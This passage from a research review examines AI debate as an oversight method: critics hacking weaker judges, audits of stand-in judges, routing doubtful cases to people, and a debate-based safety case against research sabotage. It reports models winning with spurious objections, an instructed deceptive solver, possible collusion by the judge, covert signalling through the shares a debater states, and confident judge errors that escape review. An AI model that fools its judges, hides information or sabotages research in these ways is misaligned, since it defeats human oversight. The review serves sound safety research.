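
In another test, they told the players to be dishonest. Alice's prompt asked for a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first she obeyed, though she sometimes revealed the instruction ("Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer"). But solving the problem was an easier way to win votes, and her accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. Her accuracy recovered with or without a critic, so the result is stronger evidence that training can override a prompt than that debate helps. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct.

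When both players had dishonest prompts and the judge was weakened, Alice still learned to ignore hers. Bob kept inventing arithmetic errors, which the judge still believed. Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as with the normal prompts, although the judge's verdicts were worse.

### When the critic earns its reward by being right

To test whether Bob could tell which solutions were correct, Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained Bob with the answer key in two ways. In the first, he judged her solution and earned a reward for being right. He learned to do this reasonably well on new problems, so he had the ability.

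In the second, Bob earned a reward only if he convinced the frozen judge of the truth, which meant supporting Alice when she was right and refuting her when she was wrong. His reward rose only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy for him to learn from or because the judge was too hard to persuade. Kenton and colleagues did not establish which explanation was right.

This suggests that such a judge limits what debate can achieve. Even a critic who can recognise a wrong answer, and who gains nothing by lying, has trouble convincing the judge that the answer is wrong. In ordinary debate training, Bob can earn his reward more easily by exploiting the judge's blind spots. Improving the judge might therefore help more than improving the critic.

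### Higher accuracy alongside judge hacking

Concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), as Kenton and colleagues describe it, had a less reassuring result. It also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics against a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but judge hacking grew worse during training. The critic learned to attack correct solutions with forceful but spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more of these solutions.

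The solver improved even though the judge got worse, which is possible as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. It makes many mistakes, but a correct solution still receives three times the average reward of a wrong one, so the solver can keep learning. The solver would stop improving if the critic got the judge to reject every solution, as seems to have happened in the DeepMind runs without a word limit.

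Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the choice of model and problems. The policy in the other experiment, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, could already solve nearly all of its problems, which came from MATH, an easier collection. The judge could already assess most of the solutions correctly. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the experimenters limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens, which artificially lowered its accuracy. The Gemini policy still had much to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions.

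The rules of the game may matter just as much. In both experiments, the critic gained only when the judge rejected a solution, and it wrote after reading that solution. In the longer version of the other game, it also had the last word, and it learned to agree with the solution at first and condemn it at the end. Its critiques could run to 768 tokens (very roughly 575 words), nearly four times the longest limit in the DeepMind runs. DeepMind's critic also dominated the game when it could write freely, so the two results may agree more than they first appear to.

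### Does the critic need training?

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment used a cheaper method that involved no training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique, which cost about $500 per question. A weaker model then estimated the probability that each solution was correct, given the critique and any rebuttal.

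The researchers simulated training by selecting among samples. For a stronger solver, they drew several solutions and kept the one the judge rated highest. For a stronger critic, they drew several critiques and kept the one that most lowered the judge's rating of the solution. This let them strengthen either player separately and measure how often the selected solution was right.

On ten programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic made them more convincing to the judge but less often correct. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this. Choosing the most damaging critiques made no reliable difference on these problems, or on grid puzzles and formal proofs. A rebuttal improved accuracy on the programs and puzzles but reduced it on the proofs.

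In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers reports that several critiques did help when they averaged the judge's ratings over them. Picking the harshest critique instead added very little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Similarly, in the MNIST rerun, averaging over random evidence did nearly as well as debate. Perhaps critics help more by giving the judge extra chances to notice a mistake than by competing.

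Kenton and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about training the critic. When they used a frozen critic in preliminary runs, Alice did no better than with no critic, and they infer that Alice and the critic must learn together. Both findings could be right, because Arcadia's solver chose from 50 fixed solutions, whereas a policy in training can keep changing until it finds something the frozen critic doesn't object to.

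Selection also can't teach the solver a trick that works on every question, as Arcadia Alignment acknowledges. Such tricks seem to be much of what a policy learns from a judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the policy that learned from the answer key did much better on those problems than on new ones, while the policy that learned from the judge showed a smaller gap in its rewards. Ways of pleasing the judge apparently carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. If so, a policy trained on even a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could learn habits that it uses on all problems.

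Arcadia's evidence is also limited. Its main tests used 28 questions, and its estimates are too noisy to rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic. Stronger critics did help on about half of the programming problems, because they found inputs for which the program gave the wrong answer.

One of those cases is less encouraging, because the judge reached the right verdict by accepting a false calculation. The task was to compute how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree. For a centre with two branches of length one, the program's formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6, and the judge put the program's chance of being right at 59%. A stronger critique gave 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct value is 5, since reaching the first branch takes one step, returning to the centre takes another, and reaching the second branch takes three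 more on average. The program was therefore wrong, as the stronger critique claimed, but so was that critique's calculation.

### Beyond problems with an answer key

Kenton and colleagues think the most important open question is whether debate would help on tasks with no checkable answer, such as summarising a long document or weighing conflicting values. The judge can test a doubtful mathematical claim by calculation, but it has less to test claims against on these tasks, so a critic's confident but empty objection might succeed more often.

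Mathematics is harder for the judge in one respect, because the verdict depends only on Alice's final answer and flawed reasoning can still produce the right number. If Bob exposes a mistake in one step, the judge may have to solve the whole problem to know whether the answer is wrong. That removes the main advantage debate was supposed to offer, which is that the judge need check only a single point. Debate might work better on a task where the judge could reject a solution for faulty reasoning.

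The two models also came from the same company and had similar designs and training data. A person judging a much more capable system would have different blind spots, and so might a reward predictor trained on that person's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues reply that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, and their set-up is realistic for that case.

For tasks without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues suggest scoring the results with a more powerful language model that wasn't used in training, in place of known correct answers. But in Zhou's experiments, even a judge that wasn't used in training accepted more of the policy's wrong answers afterwards. If the weaker and stronger judges share a flaw, both would approve the same mistakes, and the developer would not see the problem in either score.

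## Using scarce human judgements to check the stand-in and to decide disputes

A developer who trains debaters against a stand-in can still collect some human verdicts. People can judge a sample of the debates the stand-in has judged, which shows how often they disagree with it. The developer can also change the debate rules so that each verdict takes a person less work.

### Auditing a random sample

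Suppose that people judge 300 debates, drawn at random from those the stand-in has judged, and disagree with it on 15. The estimated rate of disagreement is 15/300, or 5%. For a rate *p* measured on *n* cases, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The estimated rate here is 5%, and the true rate is probably between 2.5% and 7.5%. At 11 minutes per debate, the audit takes 55 hours. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many debates, or 220 hours.

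If people agree with the stand-in on all 300, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which can't be right. If the true disagreement rate were 1%, the chance of 300 agreements in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The audit therefore gives an upper bound of about 1%, at 95% confidence. In the illustrative run, where the stand-in judges 995,000 debates, a 1% rate would still mean nearly 10,000 disagreements.

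The 15 debates the stand-in misjudged are worth reading as well as counting. Unrelated errors would do little harm, but if the stand-in favoured the wordier debater in all 15, the debaters could learn to win by using more words.

Comparing the stand-in with people is fair only if both judge the same material. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), people read a court's opinion and the dissent together before labelling them. Every model agreed with these people more often when it also read the two together rather than separately.

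### When people disagree with one another

To interpret how often the stand-in disagrees with human judges, we need to know how often two people would disagree about the same debates. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people checked whether chatbot responses broke particular rules. An LLM judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time, so replacing the judge with another person would have made little difference to the agreement rate.

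Even a perfect stand-in can often disagree with individual judges. If 80% of people favour Alice in every debate and 20% favour Bob, two people chosen at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A stand-in that always gives the majority's verdict agrees with a random person 80% of the time, which is the highest rate possible. On the four detective stories, a stand-in that gave the majority verdict for each story would have disagreed with about 35% of individual judges.

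To interpret an audit, a developer needs two people to judge at least some of the same debates. Comparing overall agreement rates may not be enough. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes an LLM judge that sorted chatbots' replies to users who disagreed with them. In classifying what became of the chatbot's original claim, the judge agreed with a person almost as well as two people agreed with each other (0.52 and 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But when both people chose the same one of four categories, the judge chose it only 44.9% of the time. Merging the four categories into two raised this to 85.2%. A reward predictor may do better because a debate has only two possible winners, but a developer should still look separately at the debates that people find clear.

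### Audits go out of date

An audit uses 300 debates from the current version of the debaters. In Wang's experiments, an audit before training would have missed most of the wrong answers that the 3B judge later accepted.

An audit that finds no errors can also miss arguments that training will make common. Suppose one debate in a thousand contains an argument that wrongly wins over the stand-in. An audit of 300 debates would have a 74% chance of including no such debate. If each round of training doubled the odds of such an argument, about half of debates would contain one after ten rounds.

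The developer therefore has to repeat the audit as the debaters change. Auditing 300 debates at each of 20 points in training would take 1,100 hours and 6,000 verdicts, more than the 5,000 used to train the predictor. The same verdicts can test the current predictor and then help train the next one. The testing has to come first, because a predictor will look too good on debates it has already trained on.

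### When a model judge saves human labels

Developers also want to know how good the policy's answers are, for instance what share are correct. They can have people label a random sample, or measure a model judge's error rates and have the judge label a much larger sample. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) worked out when using the judge makes the estimate cheaper, in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*.

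The judge's verdicts need correcting, because it rejects some correct answers and accepts some wrong ones. If it accepts a share *s* of the correct answers, a share *f* of the wrong ones and a share *q* of all answers, the share that is really correct is

θ = (q − f) / (s − f)

The lowest cost of estimating θ in this way is

C = (√(c_H × A) + √(c_L × D))² / τ²

- c_H is the cost of one human label.
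- c_L is the cost of one verdict from the judge.
- τ is the standard error that the developer will accept. A value of 0.025 gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus five points.
- A = [θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(f(1 − f))]² / (s − f)². It measures the uncertainty about the judge's error rates, which only human labels can reduce.
- D = q(1 − q) / (s − f)². It measures the uncertainty from running the judge on a limited sample, which more verdicts from the judge can reduce.

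Labelling a random sample by hand costs c_H × θ(1 − θ) / τ². The judge therefore saves money when

(√A + √(D × c_L / c_H))² < θ(1 − θ)

If the judge's verdicts are free, this becomes A < θ(1 − θ).

Early in training, 70% of the answers were correct, and the hypothetical judge used earlier to explain the Matthews correlation accepted 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, so it was right 84% of the time. But A is 0.335 and θ(1 − θ) is 0.21, so using this judge would require 60% more human labels than doing without it. For a standard error of 0.025, it would require 537 labels instead of 336.

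With a judge that accepted 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, the estimate would need only about 130 human labels if the judge's verdicts were free. If a human label cost $1.33 (11 minutes at the US minimum wage) and a verdict from the judge cost one cent, the estimate would cost about $235, compared with $447 with human labels alone.

Choi and colleagues had eight models check each other's answers to multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairs of judge and policy. On MMLU-Pro, a set of text questions, only six pairs would have reduced the number of human labels needed, even if the judge's verdicts were free. On MMMU-Pro, where the questions include images, none would have.

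The best pair was GPT-5.5 checking Llama-3.1-8B, which needed about 31% fewer labels. In that pair, a strong model checks a much weaker one, which is the reverse of scalable oversight. When Claude Sonnet 5 checked GPT-5.5, it was right 84% of the time but would have needed four times as many labels as checking by hand. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

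These results are somewhat optimistic because they leave out the work of finding enough correct and incorrect answers to measure the judge's two error rates. They also assume that human labels are right and that the judge's error rates stay the same, but training against the judge changes those rates. After Alice learns to fool the hypothetical judge, it accepts 93% of her answers. Correcting this with the old error rates gives (0.93 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 105% correct, when the true figure is 70%. The developer can at least see that 105% is impossible. If the judge had come to accept half of the wrong answers and still 90% of the correct ones, the estimate would have been 80%, and the developer could easily have believed it.

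Choi and colleagues also tested a more efficient way to sample answers for hand labelling. They grouped answers by the policy's stated confidence, sampled each group at random and weighted the results by group size. This works even if the confidence is badly calibrated, because it only determines the grouping. With 200 labels divided in proportion to group size, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points, whereas simple random sampling would give about 2.8. Taking equal numbers from every group raised the error to 4.56 points, because it used many labels on a few unusual answers.

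### Sending doubtful cases to people

An audit spreads human verdicts evenly across debates. They could instead go to the debates on which the stand-in is least confident, as Christiano and colleagues chose clips on which their predictors disagreed. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had a cheap model judge first and passed a case to a stronger model when the cheap one was not confident enough. Their method could guarantee a chosen rate of agreement with people on the cases the models decided. On one set of chatbot comparisons, it guaranteed over 80% agreement while deciding almost 80% of cases. GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement when it decided every case.

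*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) improves the measure of a judge's doubt. It has the judge compare two responses twice, with the order swapped, and averages the probabilities. If the judge gives a response a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average is 60%, and the apparent confidence disappears. Swapping the order is harder in a debate with replies, because the second speaker is answering the first.

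Badshah and colleagues use cases that people have already judged to choose a threshold for accepting verdicts. If the limit on errors is 5%, each correct verdict that the threshold lets through adds 0.05 to a total and each wrong one subtracts 0.95. The total has to reach at least 1. With 15 errors in 300 debates, the total is 285 × 0.05 − 15 × 0.95 = 0, so the stand-in could not decide them all. If leaving out the 40 most doubtful debates removes eight of the errors, the total becomes 253 × 0.05 − 7 × 0.95 = 6, and the threshold is acceptable. Badshah and colleagues pick the loosest threshold that passes. With a limit of 10%, their judges were wrong on 9.7% to 9.9% of the verdicts they gave, and decided up to 2.4 times as many cases as simpler methods allowed under the same limit.

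In debate training, even a small share of doubtful cases is too many for people to judge. Sending 40 of every 300 debates to a person would require about 133,000 human verdicts in the illustrative run, or 24,000 hours of work. A developer who could collect only 5,000 verdicts could send one debate in 200. The remaining doubtful debates would get either no reward or an unreliable one.

### Doubt that a person can resolve

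Some debates that the predictor is unsure about are also a poor use of a human judge's time. If people split evenly over a debate, a good predictor should give each side a 50% chance, and one more verdict will hardly change that. A predictor may also give 50% because its training data included nothing like the debate, and in that case a verdict would help train it. The legal study found that models were less certain about questions on which people disagreed, so choosing the most uncertain cases may mostly select the contested ones.

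*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates doubt due to real disagreement from doubt due to ignorance by treating the judge's prediction as a certain number of human labels. If a prediction is worth five labels and gives Alice an 80% chance, it counts as four votes for Alice and one for Bob. If ten people then judge the debate and four choose Alice, the estimate becomes (4 + 4) / 15, or 53%. Much of the doubt is ignorance when there are only the judge's five votes, but with all 15, most of what remains comes from real disagreement.

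Lail tested this on ChaosNLI, in which 100 people had labelled the relation between the two sentences in each of 3,113 pairs. Sending a tenth of the pairs for more labels removed 83% more error when he chose them by the judge's estimated ignorance than when he chose them by total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well. That rule wouldn't help with debates in training, because almost none of them have human labels. The method would then have to rely on how familiar each debate was to the judge. Familiarity hardly varied in ChaosNLI, so this part of the method remains untested on real disagreements.

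Asking the judge how confident it is seems a bad substitute. Lail gave an OpenAI model descriptions of weighted three-sided dice and asked it to predict the results of 100 rolls.

| What the description revealed | Error in the prediction (0 to 2) | Stated confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| A weak hint | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| The direction of the bias | 0.34 | 59.1 |
| Nearly everything | 0.007 | 14.8 |

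The model was most confident when it knew nothing, and had little confidence in its best predictions.

### Confident mistakes

All of these methods let the stand-in decide the debates where it appears sure. Swapping the order of two responses removes a preference for whichever comes first, but a judge that prefers longer responses will prefer them in either order. That judge will therefore appear sure, and no person will review the case.

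The guarantees don't prevent this, because they limit only the average error rate, and every permitted error could be of the same kind. They also hold only if the later cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold, as if all of them had been shuffled together, which stops being true once the debaters change.

Training makes the problem worse because it rewards debaters for making the stand-in confident. If a debater's reward is the stand-in's predicted chance that the debater won, the reward is higher when that chance rises from 60% to 97%, whether or not the debater is right. As the debaters improve, the debates in which they most successfully mislead the stand-in become the ones it is least likely to send to a person. Lail similarly acknowledges that his method has no defence against a judge that deliberately makes cases look familiar.

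If people judge only the doubtful debates, they will see none of the stand-in's confident mistakes, however many debates they judge. A developer therefore also needs people to judge a random sample of all debates, including those where the stand-in is confident. If the stand-in were confidently wrong on one debate in 200, a random sample of 300 would have a 78% chance of including at least one such mistake.

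### Checking one step of a long argument

Human judges could also give more verdicts if each took less time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how little of a debate a judge needs to read when one debater cross-examines the other. They represent the question as a circuit, a fixed arrangement of simple steps called gates. Each gate takes two yes-or-no values and produces one.

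Suppose a traveller may enter a country with a passport and a visa, or with a residence permit and a return ticket. This traveller has a passport and a return ticket but no visa or permit. The circuit has three gates. The first outputs "yes" if the traveller has both a passport and a visa, the second if the traveller has both a permit and a ticket, and the third if either of the first two does. Alice wrongly claims that the traveller may enter.

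1. Alice writes down a value for every gate. To end with "yes" she has to falsify at least one, so she writes "yes" for the passport and visa.
2. Bob names that gate.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob named, Alice's value for it and its two inputs. The traveller has a passport but no visa, so the value should be "no", and Alice loses.

If Alice had falsified a different gate, Bob would have named that one. If her claim had been true, she could have filled in every gate honestly, and Bob would have had no error to name.

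Bob's choice of gate accounts for the log₂(*s*) bits in the bound of log₂(*s*) + 3, so when the number of gates grows from a million to a billion, the number of bits the judge reads rises only from 23 to 33. The judge could not read much less. Each bit has two possible values, so 19 bits can lead the judge to at most about half a million different places, which is too few if the answer can depend on any of a million facts. The same method covers every question in PSPACE, the large class of problems that debate can settle in theory, and the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

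The proof requires debaters with unlimited computing power, a judge who never makes a mistake, and that everyone know the exact circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when debaters have limited ability, when the debaters can't inspect the workings of the judge, such as a language model, and when questions depend on human values.

Mistakes by the judge matter a great deal here. If the judge misjudges one gate in a thousand, then in a correct computation with a million gates, Bob has about a thousand places where he could make a false accusation and win. A longer computation gives a dishonest debater more of these mistakes to choose from, even though the judge has barely more to read.

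### When the disputed step is a human judgement

The gates in a real debate would often be questions for a person. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives the example of a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice has to find the relevant studies, exclude those with clear flaws in their methods, and combine the rest. When she excludes a study, she states what share of people would agree that it is flawed, say three quarters. If Bob disputes that figure, people are asked only whether the study is flawed, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her figure.

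"Doubly-efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge can do their work in a reasonable time. The number of human judgements per debate stays constant however long the review is, provided that small errors in people's answers don't change the result much. This condition holds for an average, but not for whether an odd or even number of people said yes, because one changed answer reverses that result.

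A constant number can still be enormous. When people's answers vary, the protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* puts the disputed question to people

192 × (150K)² × log 100

times, where K is the most by which an error in the individual judgements can grow in the final result. With K = 1, that is about 20 million answers. The researchers chose these numbers to make a proof work, and one could certainly manage with fewer. But the protocol has to detect an error of one part in 600 in Alice's figure, and estimating a share near three quarters that precisely takes about 260,000 answers by the ordinary sampling formula. If people's answers never varied, a handful would be enough.

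Even then, training requires a verdict on every debate. If checking one step took 30 seconds instead of the 11 minutes that a full debate takes, judging a million debates would take about 8,300 hours instead of 183,000. That is a year's work for four people instead of 92. The total still grows in proportion to the number of debates, however little the judge reads in each one.

A stand-in reduces the number of debates that people judge, so the two approaches could work together. The stand-in would decide the disputed step, and people would audit a sample of its decisions. Auditing 300 decisions at 30 seconds each would take two and a half hours instead of 55. In the theory, however, real people answer the judge's questions. The debaters may predict human judgements, but the judge consults people so that the verdicts are ones people would give. The researchers expect that a reward model replacing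 the judge would be flawed, and ask whether their results could extend to a judge that answers some questions wrongly.

Auditing verdicts would also miss a problem described in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026). Alice's stated shares only have to be close enough to the truth, so she can put each one slightly too high or too low without losing. These choices can convey information unrelated to the question, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues suggest checking for errors that persist over several rounds, which limits Alice's freedom but gives the judge more work.

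### The stand-in in a safety case

In a safety case, a developer sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system for a given purpose. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. They want to show that it won't sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. The system works in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, sends back a paper and is then reset. The argument has four main claims:

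- Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
- A system that plays the game well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
- That share stays small while the system is in use, because debate training continues.
- The system can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The second claim depends on what Buhl and colleagues call "good human input". They imagine a process too large to run in practice, in which the debaters explore every possible argument and a simulated human judge decides each one. Debate is supposed to reach the same answers by following a single path through those arguments. The answers are useful only if the simulated judge is reliable, so the sketch needs limits on both how far people's judgements depart from the truth and how far the simulation departs from people's judgements. Buhl and colleagues are concerned only with systematic errors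 because they expect random ones to cancel out during training.

To test the human judges, they propose trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can check the verdicts against known answers. They point out that people who judge well on those subjects may not do so on others, that people may have biases nobody has noticed, and that it isn't clear how small the errors need to be.

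For the simulation, they worry mainly that the judge model might deliberately misrepresent what people would decide, perhaps in collusion with the system it judges. They suggest tests to show that the judge can't deceive in this way. These tests wouldn't detect ordinary judge hacking, which doesn't require the judge to deceive anyone.

Suppose the stand-in wrongly favours a kind of false result, and the system learns to produce it. The system then plays the game well, so the first claim still holds, but it gives wrong answers more often than the second claim allows. Further training doesn't correct this, because the same stand-in supplies the reward. Suppose also that the system takes 1,000 actions in a run and that sabotage requires 50 errors. At a 1% error rate, the system makes 10 errors and the final claim holds. If the stand-in's mistakes raise the rate to 6%, the system makes 60, which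 is enough for sabotage under the sketch's deliberate assumption that a system would use every error as harmfully as it could.

As a final check, the sketch requires the paper to pass several separate debates. If a false paper had an independent 10% chance of passing each debate, it would pass five in a row once in 100,000 attempts. But if the stand-in reliably accepts that kind of falsehood, the paper would pass all five.

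Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the argument to secure. UK AISI, the government institute where most of them work, says in a post presenting the paper that the argument "isn't that strong with current techniques" and that the gaps may not be fixable. It hopes better rules could help, such as letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased.

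*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases of this kind for departing from practice in long-established safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to deal with hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI safety cases tend to justify a system after it is built. For a stand-in judge, following the older practice would mean deciding before training how much disagreement with human judges is acceptable, and continuing the audits for as long as its verdicts supply the reward.
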